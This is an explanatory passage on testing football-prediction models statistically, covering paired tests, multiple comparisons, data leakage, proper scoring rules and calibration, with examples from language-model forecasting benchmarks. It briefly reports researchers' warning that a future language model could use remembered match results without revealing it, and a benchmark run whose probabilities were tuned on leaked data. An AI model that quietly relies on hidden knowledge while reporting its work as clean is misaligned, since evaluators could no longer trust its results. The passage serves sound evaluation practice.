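McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven to be luck. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for comparing two classifiers on the same cases. If the predictor alone is right *b* times and the baseline alone is right *c* times, then

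*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = (170 − 95)/√265 ≈ 4.6

The *z* value measures the predictor's lead over the baseline in standard errors. A value above 1.645 passes a one-sided 5 percent test, and luck alone would produce a value of 4.6 or more about twice in a million tests.

With 100 matches in the same proportions, the counts would be about 17 and 9.5, and *z* would be only about 1.5. Luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 7 percent of the time. The predictor would still be 7.5 points more accurate than the baseline, but 100 matches are too few to rule out luck.

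The *z* formula is an approximation that is least reliable when the counts are small. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), which compares programs that identify plant communities, uses exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25 cases that one program gets right and the other gets wrong. With 25 or more, it subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts to make the test slightly more cautious. This correction lowers the imaginary predictor's *z* from 4.6 to 4.5.

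Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of matches would give a *z* of only 3.4. This mistake weakens the test more when the two predictors are very similar. Suppose two models make different predictions in just 20 of 1,000 matches, and the first is right in 15 of those. Treated as separate samples, their accuracies differ by less than half a standard error. The exact paired test gives a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning two equally good models would split the 20 matches at least that unevenly 4 percent of the time.

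### Bootstrap, permutation and Diebold–Mariano tests

McNemar's test works only for picks. For probability forecasts, the analyst scores both forecasts of each match and tests whether the average difference could be zero. A paired bootstrap does this by imitating new samples of matches:

1. Draw as many matches as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
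2. Keep both forecasts of each match together, and calculate the average difference in score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the differences.

Pitcan used this method to compare the goals model with the betting market over 2,660 matches. The score was the ranked probability score (RPS), a squared-error measure for ordered outcomes in which lower is better. The model scored 0.1972, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1921 to 0.2024, and the market scored 0.1905, with an interval from 0.1856 to 0.1957. The market's lead is clear even though these intervals overlap, because the paired difference was 0.0067, with an interval from 0.0046 to 0.0088, which excludes zero.

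A permutation test assumes that the two forecasters are equally good, so each match's difference in score could as easily have favoured the other forecaster. Schröder and colleagues therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random 10,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the actual average. For right-or-wrong picks, sign-flipping is equivalent to the exact form of McNemar's test.

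The Diebold–Mariano test, common in economics and weather forecasting, uses a formula instead of repeated sampling. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) gives it as

*t* = √*n* × (average difference in score)/(standard deviation of the differences)

The bootstrap interval for Pitcan's comparison implies a *t* of about 6. The market's lead is much less clear from the picks alone. Its picks were 1.4 percentage points more accurate, and if exactly one of the two forecasters was right in 10 percent of matches, McNemar's *z* would be about 2.3. Comparing probabilities usually reveals a difference in fewer matches because it also uses those in which both forecasters made the same pick with different confidence. The choice of score also matters, which *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) examines with simulated forecasters.

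If the differences between model and market vary as much in other samples, the expected *t* would be about 2.4 for one Serie A season and 1.2 for 104 matches, the number in a World Cup. A judge with only 104 matches would probably not have detected the market's lead.

The *t* formula relies on an approximation that improves as the sample grows, so *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) advises making the test period as long as possible. The standard deviation also needs adjusting if errors in successive forecasts are correlated. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), even ideal forecasts made *k* steps ahead can have correlated errors up to *k* − 1 steps apart. In football, a model that overrates a club may repeat the error every week until its rating is corrected. One precaution is to resample whole weeks of matches in the bootstrap.

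*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many yes-or-no events a forecaster needs to show a lead over prediction-market prices. It uses the two-outcome Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). In its main example, each event has an even chance and the forecaster differs from the market by 15 percentage points. Detecting a true lead of 0.02 with 80 percent power then takes about 350 events, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

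These numbers are optimistic for an even contest. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right leads the market by the square of the gap between their probabilities, so a 15-point gap gives a lead of 0.0225. With a gap of only 5 points, the lead is 0.0025, and the same formula gives about 2,500 events.

### What 104 matches could not show

The seven language models in LLM-SoccerArena had average Brier scores over the 104 World Cup matches ranging from 0.506 for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.546 for the worst, Mistral Large 2512. In this three-outcome form of the score, giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. Schröder and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of models and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons.

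The results don't show that the models are equally good. The 95 percent interval for Gemini's accuracy runs from 54.0 to 72.6 percent, so differences between the models could still be large. The strongest evidence was for GPT-5.5 over Mistral, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.055. Gemini had a larger average lead over Mistral but weaker evidence for it, because the tests also depend on how much the lead varies from match to match.

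Web search did improve forecasts for the same 104 matches, lowering the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.045. This comparison averages over all seven models, which probably removes some of the noise in individual forecasts. Still, the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from 0.004 to 0.040, so the benefit could be very small or substantial.

### Testing many predictors at once

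A test at the 5 percent significance level passes a useless predictor one time in 20, so repeated testing will eventually produce a false success. If all seven models in LLM-SoccerArena were equally good, testing all 21 pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons would still produce about one significant difference on average.

Schröder and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. The uncorrected *p*-value for the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mistral must therefore have been about 0.0026. That would look like strong evidence if it came from a single test, but it is the smallest of 21 *p*-values.

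The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any false finding. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both kinds of correction and applies them to every pair of models, so an author can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

Leaderboards can also make luck look like skill, even without formal tests. If 20 people toss coins to predict 100 even games, the best of them will get about 59 right on average. Someone who sees only the winner's record may think the winner has skill. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new matches.

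Developers also make many comparisons while building a predictor. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked an experienced football modeller to build a betting strategy for a Premier League season. The modeller designed about 260 features, or inputs calculated from the data, and kept fewer than 10. Several had worked well over a few seasons but failed in the final test on past data. If all 260 had been useless, about 13 would still have passed a test at the 5 percent significance level.

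### Many forecasts of one match

Extra forecasts of the same match add much less evidence than extra matches. LLM-SoccerArena collected 8,736 forecasts but covered only 104 matches. For an accuracy of 62 percent, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points with 8,736 independent forecasts and 4.8 with 104. Using the smaller error would make trivial differences look significant.

Schröder and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.943 between the probabilities that different models gave for the same match. When an underdog wins, nearly all the models score badly.

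If *m* predictors each forecast *n* matches, and *r* is the average correlation between their successes, the effective number of independent forecasts is

effective number = *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The twelve Chinese models in Yicai's report made 1,200 picks on 100 World Cup matches. If *r* was 0.8, those picks carried about as much information on the models' average accuracy as 122 independent ones. The standard error of their 65.7 percent average would then be 4.3 percentage points, instead of the 1.4 it would be if all 1,200 picks were independent.

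Running the same model several times can also make an edge look more significant than it is. Grady and colleagues ran each of five language models through the same season five times, then pooled the returns from each matchday to compare the models. They warn that this may overstate significance, because all the runs share one schedule of matches.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models give standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. When its test includes several wordings of the same question, it resamples whole questions instead of individual answers. The equivalent in football is to resample whole matches and keep all forecasts of the same match together, as Schröder and colleagues did.

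### False edges from leaked information

Significance tests can't detect leakage, which occurs when a predictor has information that wasn't available before the match. The resulting edge isn't due to luck, so adding more matches only makes the false result look more certain.

Pitcan's study measured how much a small leak can distort results. In an independent audit, a one-line error deliberately added at the boundary between past and future matches improved the goals model's RPS by 0.0123, from 0.1972 to about 0.1849, so the model appeared to beat the market's 0.1905. With the standard error from the original comparison, that false lead would have a *t* of about 5.

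The audit also found that some of the software's safety checks were ineffective. One still passed when the program contained a deliberate leak, and another checked only that the probabilities added up to 1. Pitcan corrected both before producing the published results.

In *KellyBench*, results leaked into the backtest (a trial run on past matches) or the predictions in 7 of the 25 runs. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 had a backtest return of 9,858 percent because it had adjusted its probabilities using the full training set, but it made 21.5 percent in the simulated season.

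Language models can also recall the results they are supposed to predict. While deciding on bets for the 2023–24 season, GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 at home to Manchester City. It followed its statistical model instead, as instructed, but Grady and colleagues point out that a future model could use such knowledge without revealing it.

A model can gain an edge over the baseline by remembering what a season was like overall, even if it recalls no individual result. Premier League matches in 2023–24 averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and there were 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. A model that remembered this could give draws less probability than earlier data would justify. Testing on matches that haven't been played yet rules out both kinds of memory.

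### A football predictor with 99.5 percent accuracy

Patel's master's dissertation, *Predicting Football Match Outcomes with Ensemble Machine Learning Models* (2024), reports 99.5 percent accuracy on Premier League results. For comparison, the betting market was right in 54.8 percent of Pitcan's Serie A matches. Patel suggests that carefully selecting inputs and balancing the three outcomes may explain the advantage over earlier studies.

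The order of Patel's steps caused two leaks. Patel started with 760 matches and used all of their results to choose the 20 most informative columns of data. Patel then oversampled with SMOTE, which blended similar real matches to create 109 artificial away wins and 172 artificial draws, giving each outcome 347 examples. Patel set aside 20 percent of the 1,041 examples for testing only after both steps.

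Choosing the columns before splitting off the test set let the test results influence the model's design. Oversampling before the split put artificial matches into the test set and allowed examples closely related to the test matches into the training data. It also made draws a third of the examples, though they were only 23 percent of the real matches.

These two mistakes probably can't explain 99.5 percent accuracy. About three-quarters of the test examples would have been real matches, and the model made roughly one error in 209 examples, so it must have predicted nearly all of the real matches correctly too.

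A more likely explanation is that the inputs contained the result. Patel's data came from football-data.co.uk, whose files include full-time scores and shots. Patel describes removing the date, division, kickoff time, two handicap columns and any incomplete columns, but doesn't mention removing the goals. If both teams' goals remained, the program only had to learn which number was larger. Patel doesn't confirm that goals or other match statistics were among the 20 chosen columns, so this is an inference.

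### Checklist for a clean test

1. Before seeing any results, write down the outcome labels, the baseline, the score and the main comparison.
2. Decide on the smallest edge worth finding, and calculate how many matches it requires.
3. Train on earlier matches, choose settings on a later period, and score the final period once.
4. Check that every input was available when the predictor made its forecast. Goals, shots and cards from the match itself must go.
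5. Select features, adjust probabilities and oversample using the training matches only. Leave the test matches as they are.
6. Test language models on future matches, and store each forecast with the time it was made.
7. Score the predictor and the baseline on the same matches, and report the difference with an interval.
8. Count matches rather than forecasts, and keep all forecasts of a match together when resampling.
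9. Report every comparison, including the failures, and correct for the total number.
10. Add a deliberate leak to confirm that the safety checks catch it.
11. If the accuracy is far above the betting market's, look for a leak before looking for an explanation of the skill.

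## Scoring the probabilities against a reference forecast

Accuracy treats a 51 percent forecast and a 90 percent forecast as the same pick. Suppose two forecasters pick the same favourites in 100 matches with two possible outcomes, and one gives every favourite a 51 percent chance while the other gives 90 percent. If 55 of the favourites win, both forecasters are 55 percent accurate, even though the second forecaster's probabilities were far too high.

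The two forecasters differ in their two-outcome Brier scores. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the favourite won, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecaster who said 51 percent scores 0.249, and the one who said 90 percent scores 0.370. Saying 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The forecaster who said 90 percent picked more winners than a coin toss would, but scored worse than a constant 50 percent forecast.

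### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives them a worse expected score.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score were the plain gap between the probability and the result, without squaring. A forecaster who believes the home side has a 60 percent chance, and says so, expects an average gap of 0.48. Saying 100 percent instead lowers it to 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration. With squared gaps, saying 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.24 and saying 100 percent gives 0.40. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*,

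expected two-outcome Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The *p*(1 − *p*) term in the expected score comes from the uncertainty of the match, so no forecaster can remove it. The rest is the penalty for a wrong probability.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the home side has a 60 percent chance of winning, any forecast above 50 percent gives the same expected accuracy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

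Even with a proper score, a prize for first place again gives forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at the University of York runs for major football competitions. A player in second place with a few matches left does best by exaggerating their probabilities and hoping for luck. MacKay led the 2010 tournament near the end and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. The remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match.

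### The Brier score, log loss and RPS

For a football match, let *p*H, *p*D and *p*A be the forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Let *o*H, *o*D and *o*A be 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the other two. The three common scores are:

- Brier score = (*p*H − *o*H)² + (*p*D − *o*D)² + (*p*A − *o*A)²
- log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual result)
- RPS = ½[(*p*H − *o*H)² + (*p*H + *p*D − *o*H − *o*D)²]

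All three scores are strictly proper, and lower is better. The Brier score here is the summed form, so with two outcomes it is twice the usual two-outcome score. MacKay halves it and reverses the sign. The convention can be identified from the score for equal chances across three outcomes, which is 0.667 in the summed form and −0.333 in MacKay's. Log loss with base-2 logarithms is in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 of the natural-logarithm units used here.

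The table scores a forecast of 45 percent for a home win, 28 for a draw and 27 for an away win.

| Result | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.454 | 0.799 | 0.188 |
| Draw | 0.794 | 1.273 | 0.138 |
| Away win | 0.814 | 1.309 | 0.368 |
| Expected, if the forecast is exactly right | 0.646 | 1.069 | 0.222 |

After a home win, for example, the Brier score is 0.55² + 0.28² + 0.27², and the RPS is half of 0.55² + 0.27².

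In the RPS column, the forecast gets its best score from a draw, even though it gave a draw only a 28 percent chance. Because *p*H + *p*D equals 1 − *p*A, the RPS is the average of two binary Brier scores, one for "home win or not" and one for "away win or not". A draw scores well on both because neither side wins, and the forecast gave each side less than an even chance of winning. The summed Brier score equals twice the RPS plus the squared error on the draw.

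Log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives the actual result zero probability. MacKay's department switched to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players who put 100% on one result late in a tournament finished with a score of minus infinity.

### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A Brier score of 0.57 means little by itself. A skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast for the same matches:

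skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A skill of zero means the forecaster matched the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. A skill of 100 percent would require knowing every result in advance.

A forecaster's measured skill depends on the reference forecast. In MacKay's version of the Brier score, ignoring the sign so that lower is better, equal chances scored 0.333 at the 2010 World Cup. Historical frequencies, about 38 percent for each side and 24 percent for a draw, scored 0.327. MacKay won with 0.298, a skill of 10.6 percent against equal chances but 8.9 percent against the historical frequencies. About half of the top 15 to 20 contestants did worse than equal chances.

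The reference also has to suit each group of matches. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that weather forecasts can appear more skilful than they are when analysts pool places with different base rates. The same can happen in football. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of matches from Japan's second division and Algeria's top division, where home teams won 39.6 and 54.4 percent of the time, and uses the combined rate of 47 percent as the reference. A forecaster who gives every match its own division's rate then has a skill of 2.2 percent on "home win or not", without knowing anything about the teams.

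Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores altogether, because they measure progress towards perfect prediction, which no forecaster can achieve, and because they are biased in small samples. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two equally good forecasters are scored by squared error, and the average skill over 20 cases is −11 percent instead of zero. The bias arises because the reference score in the denominator also varies by chance, so a fixed reference score such as 0.25 avoids it.

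Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, preferably log loss in bits. With log loss in bits, 2 raised to the power of the difference is how many times more probability one forecaster typically gave to the actual results than the other did. An analyst can publish both scores and let readers calculate the skill.

### The scores for 2,660 Serie A matches

Pitcan published all of these scores for the Serie A test period. The skill figures below use the base-rate forecaster as the reference.

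| Forecaster | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Brier skill (%) | Log loss | RPS | RPS skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 54.8 | 0.5717 | 13.0 | 0.9620 | 0.1905 | 17.8 |
| Goals model | 53.4 | 0.5862 | 10.8 | 0.9858 | 0.1972 | 14.9 |
| Base rates | 40.6 | 0.6574 | 0 | 1.0846 | 0.2318 | 0 |
| Equal chances | 40.6 | 0.6667 | −1.4 | 1.0986 | 0.2340 | −0.9 |

The goals model is a Dixon–Coles model, which adjusts the probabilities of low scores such as 0–0 and 1–1. Its skill of 10.8 percent is clear evidence that its forecasts contain information about the teams.

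The model looks closer to the market when judged by accuracy than by the probability scores. Its improvement over the base rates is 90 percent of the market's in accuracy, but 83 percent in Brier score, 84 percent in RPS and 81 percent in log loss. The model and the market often pick the same side, and accuracy doesn't reflect the market's better estimate of how likely that side is to win. Unlike accuracy, all three probability scores also distinguish the base rates from equal chances.

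Both forecasters have more skill on the RPS than on the Brier score because draws are hard to predict and the RPS leaves out the error on "draw or not". That error, which equals the Brier score minus twice the RPS, is about 0.191 for the market, 0.192 for the model and 0.194 for the base rates. The market's skill on draws is therefore only about 1.6 percent, and the model's about 1 percent.

Log loss gives perhaps the easiest figures to interpret. The market's lead over the base rates is 0.1226, or 0.18 bits per match. It typically gave the actual result a probability of 38.2 percent, compared with 37.3 for the model and 33.8 for the base rates. (These are geometric means, which multiply the probabilities instead of adding them.)

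Raw scores from different seasons are not comparable, because some seasons contain more surprises. The market's RPS was 0.1968 in 2019–20 and 0.1820 in 2020–21, a larger difference than the gap between the market and the goals model in either season. The goals model's 0.1881 in 2020–21 was better than the market's score the year before, but the market scored better than the model in both seasons.

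### Why skill looks tiny in an even contest

Suppose every match has two possible outcomes and a 55 percent favourite, and a forecaster correctly gives that side a 55 percent chance. The forecaster's expected two-outcome Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. A reference forecast of 50 percent for every match scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is 1 percent, although nobody could expect to do better.

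If the favourite's chance is 50 percent plus *d*, the forecaster gains *d* in accuracy but only *d*² in Brier score. Halving *d* halves the gain in accuracy and cuts the gain in Brier score to a quarter.

| Known favourite's chance (%) | Brier score | Skill against 50 percent (%) | Information gain (bits per match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.2496 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 55 | 0.2475 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 60 | 0.2400 | 4 | 0.029 |
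| 70 | 0.2100 | 16 | 0.119 |
| 90 | 0.0900 | 64 | 0.531 |

The information gain is the expected improvement in log loss over a coin toss, measured in bits. A gain of 0.007 bits is small for one match, but over 1,000 matches it adds up to about 7.2 bits. The results would then typically be about 150 times as probable under the forecaster's probabilities as under 50–50.

MacKay shows that the same quantity measures how fast a gambler's money can grow. Suppose the odds are even and the gambler knows that the favourite in each match has a 55 percent chance of winning. The best long-run strategy, called Kelly betting, is then to stake 10 percent of their current money on the favourite each time. After 1,000 matches, a typical gambler doing this would have about 150 times the starting sum. A gambler who knew nothing about the matches could not expect this growth. Real bookmakers take a margin,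 which would reduce the gain or turn it into a loss.

The forecaster also has to get the size of the edge right. If the favourites' true chance is 55 percent, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected Brier score of exactly 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50 percent. Overstating a five-point edge as ten points therefore eliminates all the skill, even though the picks would still be right 55 percent of the time. A gambler who bet on the same mistake would stake 20 percent of their bankroll each time and lose slightly over the long run.

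*A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz, 2021) used ratings of teams' attacks and defences to predict whether a shot would become a goal, and tested them on more than a million shots from 22 leagues. At first the forecasts scored worse than the historical share of shots that went in. The highest probabilities were too high and the lowest too low. After an adjustment for this, the forecasts could beat the historical rate, so they had contained useful information despite their poor initial score.

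A small amount of skill also takes many matches to detect. For favourites with a 55 percent chance of winning, the earlier calculations showed that it takes about 2,500 matches to detect a lead in Brier score, but only about 620 to detect a lead in accuracy. Accuracy takes fewer because it only tests whether the forecaster favours the right side. To beat a Brier score of 0.25, a forecaster who always says 55 percent needs the favourites to win more than 52.5 percent of the time.

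### Does it matter that a draw lies between the two wins?

Football researchers disagree about which score to use. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued for the ranked probability score (RPS) because football results have an order. If the home side leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. A home win is therefore closer to a draw than to an away win, and Constantinou and Fenton think a score should reflect this. None of the nine earlier studies they reviewed had used such a score.

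They supported the argument with five imaginary matches, each with two competing forecasts and a known result. These two, which both ended in home wins, are the most disputed:

| Match | Forecast (home, draw, away, %) | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60, 30, 10 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 60, 10, 30 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 50, 45, 5 | 0.455 | 1.000 | 0.126 |
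| 5 | 55, 10, 35 | 0.335 | 0.863 | 0.163 |

Constantinou and Fenton prefer the upper forecast in each match, and the ranked probability score (RPS) is the only scoring rule that rates it better both times. In match 5, the upper forecast gave the actual result a lower probability than the other forecast did. They defend their choice with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home side won't lose. The upper forecast gives this a 95 percent chance and the lower one 65 percent.

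Wheatcroft replies in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that a single result can't show which forecast was better. If a home win really had a 90 percent chance, a forecast of 90 percent was better than one of 100 percent, even if the home side won. Wheatcroft also argues that only the probability given to the actual result should count, since a home win reveals little or nothing about how likely a draw was. Someone who wants to bet on "home win or draw" should add those two probabilities and score the sum as a separate forecast.

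The objection also applies to the Brier score. In an example from MacKay, Brazil beats Ghana, and a forecast of 50, 30 and 20 percent scores better than one of 55, 45 and 0. MacKay finds this unfair because the second forecast gave the Brazilian win a higher probability.

Constantinou and Fenton's intuition has some basis. A home win is some evidence that the home side was strong, and strong sides seldom lose at home. But this is an assumption about football, and a scoring rule that contains it may reward a forecaster for something the result didn't test. Over many matches, log loss also accounts for the probabilities given to the two outcomes that didn't happen. The three probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so a forecaster who shifts too much probability away from draws scores worse whenever a match is drawn.

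Wheatcroft used simulations to test how often each score would rank a forecaster who knew the true probabilities above a second forecaster. In a variant of match 4, one forecast was 60, 25 and 15 percent, and the other was 60, 15 and 25 percent. Log loss and the Brier score did about equally well, and the RPS did clearly worse.

Both forecasts give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence for either over the other. Log loss and the Brier score rate the two forecasts equally after a home win, but the RPS gives the first a lead of 0.02, which adds noise to the comparison. Comparing the average lead with its variation suggests that the RPS needs roughly 60 percent more matches than log loss to be equally reliable in this case.

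A second simulation drew its probabilities from the odds on 39,343 English matches. Log loss again tended to identify the perfect forecaster most often. When the two forecasters were very similar, the Brier score also identified the perfect one more often than the RPS did.

The design of these simulations favours log loss, though. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to decide which of two sets of probabilities produced some results is to compare the probabilities each set gave those results, which is what log loss does. All real forecasters are wrong to some degree, and proper scores can differ on which of two imperfect forecasters is better, a question Wheatcroft leaves largely open.

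There is a stronger case for log loss when judging whether a predictor has any skill, as long as no forecast gives an outcome zero probability. The RPS suits someone who cares about each side's chance of winning and not about draws as such. Reporting both is easy, and *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) does so. The choice often makes no difference. For example, all three scores rank Pitcan's forecasters in the same order. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) points out that the RPS is identical to the two-outcome Brier score in games without draws.

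### Base rates in 3,000 prediction-market questions

Unlike even contests, uneven questions let a forecaster get a good Brier score without knowing much. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The questions covered nine subjects, including sport, politics and the weather. The models, released between September 2024 and December 2025, received only the question and couldn't search for information.

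The table covers the roughly 1,500 questions settled on or after June 30, 2025. The reference forecast in the last column uses the overall share of "yes" answers as its probability for every question.

| Forecaster | Two-outcome Brier score | Skill against 50 percent (%) | Skill against the base rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26 | 14 |
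| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 16 | 3 |
| Base rate | 0.216 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 6 | −8 |

Only the four Claude models clearly beat the base rate, although all six models seem to have skill when compared with a coin toss. The smaller Qwen model did significantly worse than the base rate, and the larger one's lead was small enough to be luck. Li and colleagues call the Claude models' lead of 0.024 to 0.033 marginal in practice, but as a skill score it is about the size of the betting market's lead over base rates in Serie A.

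Some of that lead may not come from knowledge of the individual questions. Hamill and Juras's warning applies because the reference pools all nine subjects, so a model could gain skill just by knowing that one kind of question usually ends in "no". A model may also have already read about some of the events in the test. Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, about six months after the first of these questions were settled, although it scored no better than the older Sonnet 4.5.

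Sport was the worst subject for three of the four Claude models, with Brier scores of 0.195 to 0.205. They scored 0.123 to 0.166 on the weather, but the difference doesn't show that they know less about sport, because skill also depends on the base rate. If half of the sports questions ended in "yes", always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, and a model's score of 0.205 would be a skill of 18 percent. If only 30 percent did, always forecasting the base rate would score 0.21, and the skill would be about 2 percent.

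## Checking calibration and resolution

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score in two ways. The forecasts may be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often the outcomes happen. They may also lack resolution, meaning that they fail to separate likely winners from unlikely ones. Simple arithmetic can usually correct poor calibration, but adding resolution requires better information about the matches.

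Suppose a predictor forecasts 1,000 games between a red team and a blue team, and each colour wins 500. The predictor gives red a 60 percent chance in half the games and a 40 percent chance in the other half. Red wins 58 percent of the games with a 60 percent forecast and 42 percent of those with a 40 percent forecast.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares forecasts with results for one outcome, such as a red win or a home win:

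1. List each match's forecast for that outcome and whether the outcome happened.
2. Sort the matches into bins by forecast, such as 30 to 40 percent and 40 to 50 percent.
3. In each bin, calculate the average forecast and the share of matches in which the outcome happened.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.
5. Draw the diagonal line on which the two are equal.
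6. Add an error bar to each point, and a bar chart of the number of forecasts in each bin.

The red and blue example has two points, a 60 percent forecast with a 58 percent result and a 40 percent forecast with a 42 percent result. The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, a sign of overconfidence, because the forecasts were further from 50 percent than the results justified. A line steeper than the diagonal is a sign of underconfidence.

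Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each point at the average forecast in its bin rather than at the bin's centre, where some analysts put it, because forecasts may not be spread evenly within a bin. If every forecast in the 50 to 60 percent bin is 51 percent, and the outcome happens 51 percent of the time, plotting the point at 55 percent would show an error of four percentage points that doesn't exist.

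### Calibration error and calibration slope

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up over all bins:

ECE = sum of (share of matches in the bin) × |observed share − average forecast|

In the example, both bins hold half the matches and have a gap of 0.02, so the ECE is 0.02, or two percentage points.

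The ECE doesn't show whether the forecasts were too bold or too timid. The calibration slope does, and it needs no bins:

1. Convert each forecast *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it.
2. Fit a logistic regression of the results on these values. It finds the *a* and *b* that best fit the equation: log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the forecast.
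3. Read off the slope *b* and the intercept *a*.

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. A negative intercept means that the outcome happened less than half the time when the forecast was 50 percent. In the example, the forecasts have log-odds of ±0.405 and the observed shares have log-odds of ±0.323, so the slope is about 0.80 and the intercept is 0.

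### Why "always 50 percent" is perfectly calibrated

If a forecaster gives red a 50 percent chance in all 1,000 games, the diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. Yet the forecasts don't help predict who will win any particular game. The slope can't be calculated, because that requires forecasts that differ.

By ECE alone, this forecaster beats the one who gave chances of 60 and 40 percent, even though the latter picked the winner 58 percent of the time. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a predictor can tell which side is more likely to win.

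### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley dispute, split the two-outcome Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. For each group of matches with the same forecast, let *w* be its share of all matches, *f* the forecast and *o* the observed frequency. Let *ō* be the overall frequency of the outcome. Then, adding up over the groups,

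- reliability = sum of *w*(*f* − *o*)²
- resolution = sum of *w*(*o* − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Despite its name, a low reliability term is good. For the red and blue games:

- reliability = 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.58)² + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.42)² = 0.0004
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.50)² + 0.5 × (0.42 − 0.50)² = 0.0064
- uncertainty = 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

The Brier score is 0.0004 − 0.0064 + 0.25, or 0.2440. This is a skill of 2.4 percent relative to always predicting 50 percent, which scores 0.25.

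The resolution of 0.0064 is the evidence of signal, since it is above zero only because red's win rate differed between games given different forecasts. The uncertainty depends only on the results, and the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert stress that it has nothing to do with forecast quality.

The table adds three other forecasters for the same contest.

| Forecasts for red | Red's actual win rates | ECE | Slope | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
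|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 50 |
| 52% or 48%, at random | 50% and 50% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.2504 | 50 |
| 60% or 40% | 58% and 42% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.0064 | 0.2440 | 58 |
| 70% or 30% | 58% and 42% | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.0144 | 0.0064 | 0.2580 | 58 |

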